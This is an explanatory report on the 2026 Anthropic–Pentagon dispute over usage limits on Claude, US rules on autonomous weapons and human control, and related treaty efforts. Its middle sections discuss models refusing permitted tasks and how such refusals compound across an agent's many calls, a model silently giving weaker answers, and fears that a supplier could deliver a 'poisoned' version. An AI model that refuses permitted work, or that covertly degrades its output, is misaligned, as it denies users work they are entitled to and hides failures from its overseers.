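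Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has urged the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. He also wants an explicit ban on AI attacking nuclear command systems by itself. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, would allow only humans to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on those systems. She argues that the country under attack might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack or lost control of a program. An incident channel would help if officials answered within minutes and the other side believed them.

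The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. For warning, one such safeguard would forbid two channels that confirm each other from sharing a model or training data. Another would require officers to tell the president which assessments depend on the same source, and a third would keep at least one channel that people can read without AI. A government could adopt all three without a treaty. Checking whether a rival had done so would be much harder, because software, unlike missile silos, is invisible to satellites, and no nuclear state is likely to open its warning network to foreign inspectors.

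## Who controls the model: the supplier or the armed forces

A government that promises to keep people in control may still depend on a private company for the software that advises those people. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, fought the Pentagon in court over whether a supplier may limit what the armed forces do with its product.

### How a supplier can shape military action

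A supplier's most lasting influence comes from training, which determines what a model does well and which requests it refuses. A trained refusal is part of the model, so it works even on a sealed network that the supplier cannot see. A supplier can also write limits into the contract, but these work only if the customer obeys them or the supplier finds out about a breach.

Updates give the supplier another way to control the model. A new version may refuse requests that the old one accepted, or make different mistakes. The armed forces can keep the old version, but it will become outdated. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can also cut off access, while one that has handed over a copy can only withhold the next version.

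In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) add two less deliberate kinds of supplier influence. Because officers depend on the supplier's documentation, they may be unable to work out why a model refused or altered an answer. Staffs may also adapt their expectations to whatever the dominant model does well. Once they have built their work around one model, the possibility of losing it gives the supplier bargaining power.

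Contract limits and trained refusals affect a commander's control differently. A commander under attack can break a contract and deal with the legal dispute later, but he cannot get around a model's refusal unless he has another model ready. Much of the dispute over Claude was about which kind of limit Anthropic had imposed.

### From a contract to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200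 million.

That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. In an email exchange with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of domestic surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

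On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting on 24 February he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out in the California case that the two threats implied Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

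Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence. He signed formal designations under two supply-chain laws on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said "we are very close here".

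Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, as Beck (2026) reported in *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in the California case on 26 March. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The court did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) US forces were still using Claude in the war with Iran.

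### Two laws and two rulings

The courts reached opposite results, partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious additions, data extraction or other manipulation |
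| Hostile motive | Required | Not required |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to the company | Required beforehand | Sufficient afterwards |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts, while Anthropic had insisted on its terms openly. She also found no sign that Hegseth had seriously considered milder measures, which the law requires. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

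Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, read section 4713 more broadly. He held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's reasons. The majority accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile motive, but section 4713 did not require one. It also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

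In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, which describe sabotage and malice. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that contractors must now accept a secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The National Law Review adds that the majority's reading could cover any company able to send software updates or cut off a customer who has not paid. That describes much of the software industry. The Pentagon must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are unavailable, but these requirements do little to protect suppliers if judges defer to it on both.

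On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, Foretek (2026) reported for Law360.

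Anthropic's petition for rehearing was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small sample. In early December the same court declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations, according to Lotshaw (2026), in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*.

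For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. But as of 19 October, it had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

In November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His complaint was broader than the one in the California record, where Anthropic had narrowed its restrictions to two before the talks failed.

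### Lawful orders and unreliable products

The armed forces argue that commanders answer for the result of an operation, so they need to know beforehand that their tools will work. They also argue that Congress and elected leaders, whom voters can remove, decide which uses are lawful, while Anthropic's executives are unelected. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk).

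The exact scope of an exclusion is also hard to define. A warship facing a salvo of missiles may have to fire without waiting for a person to approve each shot. If its defences used Claude, the crew would need to know whether firing this way counted as lethal autonomous warfare, and the supplier would have a say in the answer. Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Lin described this as an offer to make exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Under either account, a crew with two minutes to respond would not have time to call the supplier.

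The courts also gave different accounts of whether Anthropic had tried to interfere. The D.C. Circuit cited a dispute over whether the company's terms barred Claude from an overseas operation. In the California record, an unnamed Anthropic executive talking with another software supplier had questioned a use of Claude, but nobody recorded what the concern was. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. If both courts meant the same incident, the evidence of interference is weak. But a commander who hears about such a conversation during an operation has good reason to worry. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight.

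The supplier's case starts with its knowledge of the product. Anthropic trains and tests Claude, so it should know more than most customers about how the model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had based its proposals on its understanding of these failures and was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. A company has good reason not to sell its product for uses in which it expects the product to kill the wrong people. The Pentagon had accepted the exclusions for two years and could buy from other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

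A use can also be lawful without being safe. Brianna Rosen, an Oxford researcher, points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is internal policy, not a statute (*The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*). She also quotes a January memo in which Hegseth said the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully follow human intentions. A supplier that disagrees with that judgment about its own model has a serious reason to keep some limits on its use.

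The reliability argument applies better to weapons than to surveillance. Anthropic said that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, which would be a technical failure, but it also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values. If reliability were the only objection, the two sides could agree on a test and lift the exclusion once a model passed it, but the objection about values might remain however good the model became. Other suppliers may have different values.

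Both cases can largely be right. A company may decline to sell its product for a certain use, and the Pentagon may then decline to buy it. It is harder to settle what happens to forces that already depend on the model, and how far the government may go beyond switching suppliers. A more gradual switch would have protected operations without a public blacklist, but it would also have left a disputed product in military systems for longer.

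### The missing kill switch

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in April that it has no "kill switch" for a model in use at the Pentagon and cannot see or control what the model does there, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. The evidence in California supports this. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, it cannot view prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model does not learn or change by itself. To alter its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone may use it.

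On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but the government later largely gave up this claim. A week after his declaration, Michael described only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" version, though they conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

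The D.C. Circuit's main concern was training. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Anthropic's statement does not address this concern, because a refusal trained into a model before delivery can take effect without the company having access to it afterwards. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

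The argument that a model could refuse a military task is stronger than the evidence that it would. The refusals at a government agency occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version with fewer restrictions for national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the Pentagon's usage policy as purely contractual and found it undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means. The court also cited no case of Claude Gov refusing a military task.

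The majority's example also fits the concern poorly. If a weapon must fire without human approval, Claude's role in it might fall under the exclusion, so the Pentagon, if it respected the exclusion, would not have relied on Claude for that role. The concern applies better to tasks near the exclusion's boundary, such as combining sensor data for a missile defence crew, where officers might consider the use permitted but the model might treat it as forbidden.

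Even rare refusals matter when a system makes many requests. If a planning agent calls a model 40 times to produce one plan, and the model wrongly refuses one request in 200, about 18 percent of plans will involve at least one refusal. Testers who asked single questions would record a 99.5 percent success rate, and would have to test whole runs to find the problem.

An officer who gets an open refusal from a model at least knows that something is wrong. A model that gives a weaker answer with no sign that it is weaker is more dangerous, whether or not its maker intended this. Testing is the main protection against both problems, and it is just as necessary when the supplier has accepted every lawful use.

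### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, accepted the clause on lawful purposes while Hegseth was excluding Anthropic. According to Rosen, the safeguards OpenAI negotiated reportedly include restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and a ban on using its models to direct fully autonomous weapons. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work inside the Pentagon.

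The company seems to have kept versions of the two limits that Anthropic would not give up. But the contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether these limits add anything to existing law. If they don't, the Pentagon can still do anything the law allows. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that later reached the press, though he was criticising a competitor that had just won the business.

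The practical arrangements may matter more than the wording of the terms. A model that runs only in the cloud cannot easily steer a drone that has lost its connection. Depending on who operates the cloud, OpenAI might also be able to see or interrupt more than Anthropic could with Claude Gov. OpenAI's engineers may notice a forbidden use, but what they can do about it depends on terms that have not been made public.

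Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713, the Pentagon could probably treat limits built into OpenAI's models as manipulation too, though it has no reason to while the two sides agree. Even a supplier that accepts the government's terms therefore depends on continuing to agree with it. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power". Those suppliers may have less influence through contracts, but they still train their own models.

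### Allies who use American models

An ally that uses an American model depends on the supplier and on Washington. Rosen warns that the exclusion of Anthropic could create legal and financial problems for partners in NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Some of these partners have built Anthropic's models into shared platforms and joint programmes. They may not know whether they can legally keep using the models, who pays to replace them or how soon Washington might demand a replacement.

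Claude reaches Britain's Ministry of Defence mainly through Palantir, so a British commander could lose the tool because of a dispute between two American parties, even if Britain had taken no position on it. British ministers could object, but they were not party to the American contract. Keeping a copy of the model on British servers would prevent a sudden cut-off, but it would not help if shared systems had to exclude the model or if Britain never received the next version.

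The suppliers' limits also protect allies' citizens less than they protect Americans. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's terms prohibit mass surveillance of foreign nationals. An allied government might therefore use a model whose maker has objected to American agencies conducting mass surveillance of Americans, but not of the ally's own citizens.

Chinese state-affiliated commentators have presented the dispute as proof that the American system is unstable and that China's closer integration of companies and armed forces works better. A country choosing between American and Chinese models might worry about Washington's dispute with its own supplier. But a Chinese model would leave it dependent on a Chinese company and on a government that can direct that company with less public argument. Training its own model would give the country more control, but few countries can afford to do this, and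 the resulting model might be weaker.

### The "decision sovereignty" design

Wei and Shu propose a middle course, in which armed forces buy models but keep the system around them. They define decision sovereignty as a state's control over six parts of an AI-supported decision:

- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model handles each task
- when versions change
- where refusals and limits apply
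- what the records contain
- who gives final approval

By this definition, an officer can approve every action and still lack decision sovereignty if a supplier has determined the options.

In this design, software first labels incoming data with its source and reliability. One or more commercial models then analyse the data and return results in a common format, so that no later step depends on a particular supplier. A state-owned layer chooses the model, checks the result against the state's rules and decides whether it needs further review. An authorised person turns the result into an order, and the system records the model, its version, the prompts and any human intervention.

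Wei and Shu want four properties to protect human authority. Outputs must be contestable, so an officer can reject one without stopping the rest of the work. They must be traceable to the model, data and rules that produced them. Ambiguous or dangerous cases must go automatically to a higher level. No output may execute itself, so a model cannot start an attack or any other use of force.

For procurement, they suggest asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. A headquarters could test this by switching off its main model during an exercise and measuring how much its work slowed or worsened. In the earlier example of 40 requests, a backup model that independently refused one request in 200 would cut the share of interrupted plans from 18 percent to about 0.1 percent. The benefit would be much smaller if the two companies had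 trained their models to refuse the same things.

The design does more to reduce a supplier's hold over the armed forces than to remove the supplier's influence on the advice. The state's layer can block an answer, but when a model's training leads it to refuse a request, the layer can only send the request elsewhere. To control refusals fully, the state would have to train or retrain the model itself. The layer also cannot restore an option that no model proposed.

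The armed forces also need a replacement that works well enough. Hegseth said in February that he had many other suppliers, yet the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude. Some of that time is spent finding where contractors have built a model into other software. A common format would make the change easier, but staff would still have to test the new model and learn how it fails.

If a company such as Palantir builds the state's layer, the state may legally own the rules but need that company to change them. The state would then depend on an integrator instead of a model supplier, and the integrator may be harder to replace because every model connects through its software. Public ownership of the code would help only if the armed forces employed enough people who understood it.

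If applied strictly, the rule against self-execution would stop a model from firing a ship's defences when a missile arrives too quickly for a person to respond. Automatic referral could also leave senior officers with the same long queues that target reviewers face.

Wei and Shu's paper is conceptual, and they report no trial. They also withhold the internal methods of the "Energetic Paradigm", the approach behind their design, so other researchers can assess the general structure but not the working system. The design's separate parts are more familiar, since engineers already keep logs, hold back updates and switch between models. It is still unknown whether a headquarters can do all of this in a war while an enemy attacks the network.

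Even if military control of the model worked, it would mainly protect the state from its suppliers. The government could set strict limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, but it could also remove them without outside approval. A company's restrictions on use are a poor substitute for law because the company can change its mind or lose the contract. If the armed forces took over those limits, somebody else would have to make sure the forces kept to them.

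## The written rules on who must decide

If a company's terms no longer limit what the armed forces do with AI, the limits have to come from the government's own rules. The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It is an internal order from the deputy secretary of defense, so the department can waive or replace it without asking Congress.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

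The Department of Defense classifies a weapon as autonomous if it selects its own targets and semi-autonomous if an operator selects them. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track possible targets, point them out, prioritize the selected ones and time the shot.

Designers of both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive never defines "appropriate". Some vagueness is defensible, because the crew of a ship under missile attack cannot consider each shot, while an officer planning a raid may have days. But without a definition, it is hard for an outsider to show that a given level is too low. The rule also mostly concerns design, so a weapon can meet it by allowing for judgment even if the officer who uses it exercises very little. A separate rule requires that officer to act with "appropriate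 care" and within the law of war.

The directive does not demand a human in the loop. Officials can approve a weapon that picks its own targets and attacks them with nobody watching, if they accept that people exercised enough judgment when they planned its use. A few invented cases show where the lines fall:

| System | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank an operator chose | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
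| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against a salvo of missiles | Autonomous weapon, exempt from review | No |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank of one model | Autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |
| Program that attacks an enemy's computer network by itself | Outside the directive | No |
| Software that ranks targets for a commander | Outside the directive | No |

Before formal development of the tank-hunting drone begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, limits the time and area of engagements, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The drone needs a second approval before any unit uses it in operations, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research.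 By then the officials need test results, a completed legal review and evidence that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it doesn't work as intended.

A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials reviewed. The comparison is with the approved weapon, not its latest version, so a long series of small software updates should not escape review, provided somebody tracks their combined effect. The directive also bars combatant commanders from using an exempt defensive weapon to hunt targets without the same senior approval.

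Testers have to try these weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for unanticipated behaviour, and test again after software changes. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation oversees the standards for much of this testing. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

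The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the general rule on human judgment and the duty to conduct legal reviews still apply. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for a waiver. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report each waiver to the congressional defence committees, including the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The committees can object, but the waiver does not require their consent.

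### Software outside the directive

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover Maven or most other decision-support systems. According to published accounts, the Minab strike did not require senior review under the directive, because the missiles did not choose their target and the software did not fire anything. Even full compliance with the directive would not have required an official to check how old the site's record was.

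This makes the approval requirements uneven. A drone that picks one tank by itself needs two rounds of approval, while a program that ranks 1,000 targets a day needs none, as long as people approve what it proposes. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, cover such a program and call for data sources and methods that staff can audit, but they don't require three senior officials to review it before a headquarters starts using it.

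The House Armed Services Committee wants to close part of this gap. Its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. It would also be difficult, because officials know when to review a weapon from the date a unit first receives it, whereas a headquarters may change a planning program's data, model or ranking weights every week.

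### A revision three months late

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy did not amend the directive, but it demanded "any lawful use" terms, which Liang takes to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. On 5 June President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Annual reviews would keep the rules closer to the technology, but a weapon usually takes years to develop, so it could pass its first senior review under one version of the directive and its second under a looser version.

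A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth with six questions about the rewrite and asked for answers by 26 June. He argued that an accident with a hastily fielded weapon could kill American troops or civilians in a host country, and that the host might then withdraw American access to its bases or airspace. An enemy would therefore have a reason to cause such an accident by deceiving the weapon. This military argument for slow testing should matter even to officials who care mainly about speed. Gallego also asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by recommendations from decision-support software, which the current directive does not cover.

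The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new directive had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text apparently remains in force.

In April, without announcing it, the Pentagon approved a revision to its targeting doctrine, which sets out how staffs choose what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the revision, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried the Bloomberg report in June. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions" and predicts a move to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would shift the human from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

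The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the only public edition dates from 2018. An unnamed Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That can be true now even if the doctrine expects something else later. The official's assurance goes further than the directive, but it is not binding and does not specify which decisions are critical.

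### From directive to statute

The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the directive into its draft of the annual defence bill, which it approved in June by 18 votes to 9. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's bill is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon.

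| | Directive of 2023 | Senate committee's bill | House committee's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Internal Pentagon policy | Requirements in statute | Order in statute to revise the directive |
| Stopping a weapon | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Means to intervene or terminate, and fail-safes that allow manual control | Less specific |
| Records | Data sources that staff can audit | Records of target-selection data and logic, and a repository of failures and near misses | Less specific |
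| Planning software | Outside | Provisions on military AI as well as weapons | Inside the revised directive |
| Who can loosen it | The Pentagon | Congress and the president | The Pentagon, within Congress's instructions |

Moving a phrase into statute mainly changes who has to act. Today, an administration that wants a looser rule can sign a new directive, and its opponents have to pass a law to stop it. Under a statute, the administration would have to persuade both chambers to change the law. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both bills as reflecting efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

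A statute would also affect contracts that allow "any lawful use" of a supplier's AI. The directive is only policy, so a use that breaches it may still be lawful, and the supplier would then have no ground to object. If Congress made that use illegal, the clause would no longer cover it. The Senate text would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). That ban overlaps with one of the two exclusions that Anthropic fought to keep, though Liang finds the wording less specific on surveillance than rival Democratic proposals.

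The Senate provision would probably do less than Small Wars Journal (2026) expects. Small Wars Journal expects it to block the removal of people from the "kill chain", in effect overriding Trump's order. But the directive never required a person in every attack, so copying its phrase into law would not create that requirement. The Pentagon could still issue a new directive that defined "appropriate" loosely, and argue that it complied with both the law and Trump's order. The duties to keep records and provide a means of stopping a weapon would be harder to avoid through loose interpretation.

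A few words can change what even a specific duty requires. A separate bill before the U.S. Congress requires the secretary to ensure "to the maximum extent practicable" that operators can supervise a weapon "when appropriate given system design". The second condition could excuse a designer who builds a weapon that nobody can supervise. Another bill defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention, while the directive uses "select and engage". Read literally, the "or" would include an ordinary homing missile unless another clause excludes it, because the missile needs no further help to engage once a pilot has fired it. Just Security describes the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap. An error in a statute may last for years because correcting it takes more than the single signature needed to correct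 a directive.

Neither chamber's bill had become law by the latest reports. An attempt to begin debate in the Senate failed on 14 July, and the House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *Defense Readout* (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that committee staff were still negotiating a compromise in late November.

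Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. If the present Congress does not finish the bill by 3 January 2027, it lapses and the new committees start again. Reed, who helped to write the provisions on autonomous weapons, is in line to chair the Senate committee, so a lapse would delay the provisions but not necessarily end them. A lapse would make a presidential veto more of an obstacle if the provisions were in a bill of their own. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. By 12 November the Democrats had at least 255 seats in the House and, with allied independents, 55 in the Senate.

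The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The Senate bill would authorise a similar command, and a new combatant command requires legislation, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). But the project's leaders wrote in a memo of 30 November that, if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". They plan to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January and to have the command working by October 2027. The secretary can delegate only powers he already has, but those may be enough to settle how the command buys and uses autonomous weapons before Congress votes on whether to create it.

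### Whether anyone can check

A rule also needs people who can find out whether the forces follow it. Even when Congress requires such work by law, the Pentagon can leave too few people to do it. Part of the Pentagon's work on civilian harm has had a basis in statute since December 2022, when Congress wrote a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law to help the armed forces learn how their operations harm civilians and how to prevent it. The law did not prevent Hegseth's cuts, which left fewer than 20 people in several of the civilian-harm teams.

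If American forces struck half of the 13,000 targets hit in the first month of the Iran war, 20 specialists dividing them equally would each have had to examine about 11 every day, with no time to investigate strikes that had already gone wrong. April's targeting doctrine gives more space to reducing civilian harm, which a Joint Staff spokesperson called one of its key updates, but staffs would have to apply it largely without the specialists who used to help them. Gallego's last question was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office for autonomous weapons, had anyone dedicated to civilian harm.

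Congress can add some oversight capacity. Adam Smith, the Democrat in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised to hold more public testimony from senior officials and revive a subcommittee for investigations. Committees can subpoena records and withhold money, which a single senator cannot do. But they still depend on someone at a headquarters having logged what the software proposed.

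### Command responsibility and the missing culprit

The law has long dealt with accountability for killings that commanders did not carry out themselves. AI raises a similar problem, and people often say that nobody is accountable when it contributes to an unlawful killing. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is criminally liable for his subordinates' crimes if he had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. An American military commission applied a harsh version of the doctrine to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1945, and later international tribunals refined it. A commander who orders an unlawful attack is liable for the order itself rather than under this doctrine.

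The claim about AI starts from a real difficulty, which is that a program cannot commit a crime. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake, there may be no guilty subordinate whose crime the commander failed to prevent. The engineer did not intend the deaths, the commander did not foresee them, and the operator had no decision to make. Albrecht and colleagues worry about these "responsibility gaps".

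Responsibility is clearer in most cases involving decision support. Suppose a commander's staff have told him that 30 of the 1,000 targets a program nominated are civilian homes. If he keeps approving the list without checks, he is acting recklessly, and international tribunals have treated reckless attacks on civilians as war crimes. If he lets his officers approve targets they know to be doubtful, command responsibility may also apply to him. If nobody had reason to suspect the error, there is probably no crime, just as there would probably be none if the error were in a paper file.

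The claim is strongest when many people are each a little at fault. An engineer changes a weight, an analyst's note stays in an unconnected database, a lawyer gets two minutes, and the commander relies on a check that the software never made. Each may have been careless but not criminal. AI makes such cases more likely by involving more people, some of them employees of companies outside the chain of command, but they also happen without it. The Pentagon punished nobody for an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after staff who had watched a car for hours mistook an aid worker for a bomber.

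AI therefore does not remove accountability in general. A state remains responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, whatever software they use, and a superior can dismiss an officer for carelessness that falls short of a crime. Holding the state or the officer to account depends on evidence and on the willingness to act on it. The United States is not a member of the International Criminal Court, so in practice its own military would usually judge its officers.

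The Senate bill's provisions on records might do more for accountability than its phrase about ultimate human responsibility, because command responsibility depends on what a superior knew or had reason to know. If a repository lists 40 near misses with one program, a commander with access to it can hardly claim that he had no warning. The records could also protect an officer who raised an objection and was ignored. They would do much less if the Pentagon kept them secret and alone decided when to open an investigation.

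### The treaty talks in Geneva

Domestic rules bind only the country that makes them, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed such a treaty for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument before the convention's review conference in November 2026. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the states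 that supported a protocol or would have accepted one. It also cites The Guardian's account that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits.

The United States and Russia have argued for years that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons. That law forbids attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from fighters, whatever carries them out. But it does not specify how much a person must know or decide before a machine attacks, and supporters of a treaty want to settle that. A more practical objection to a treaty is that inspectors could not easily verify compliance, because a software update can turn a weapon that waits for approval into one that doesn't.

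The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Like Directive 3000.09, a treaty with these terms would put few limits on a program such as Maven, because a person approves its targets.

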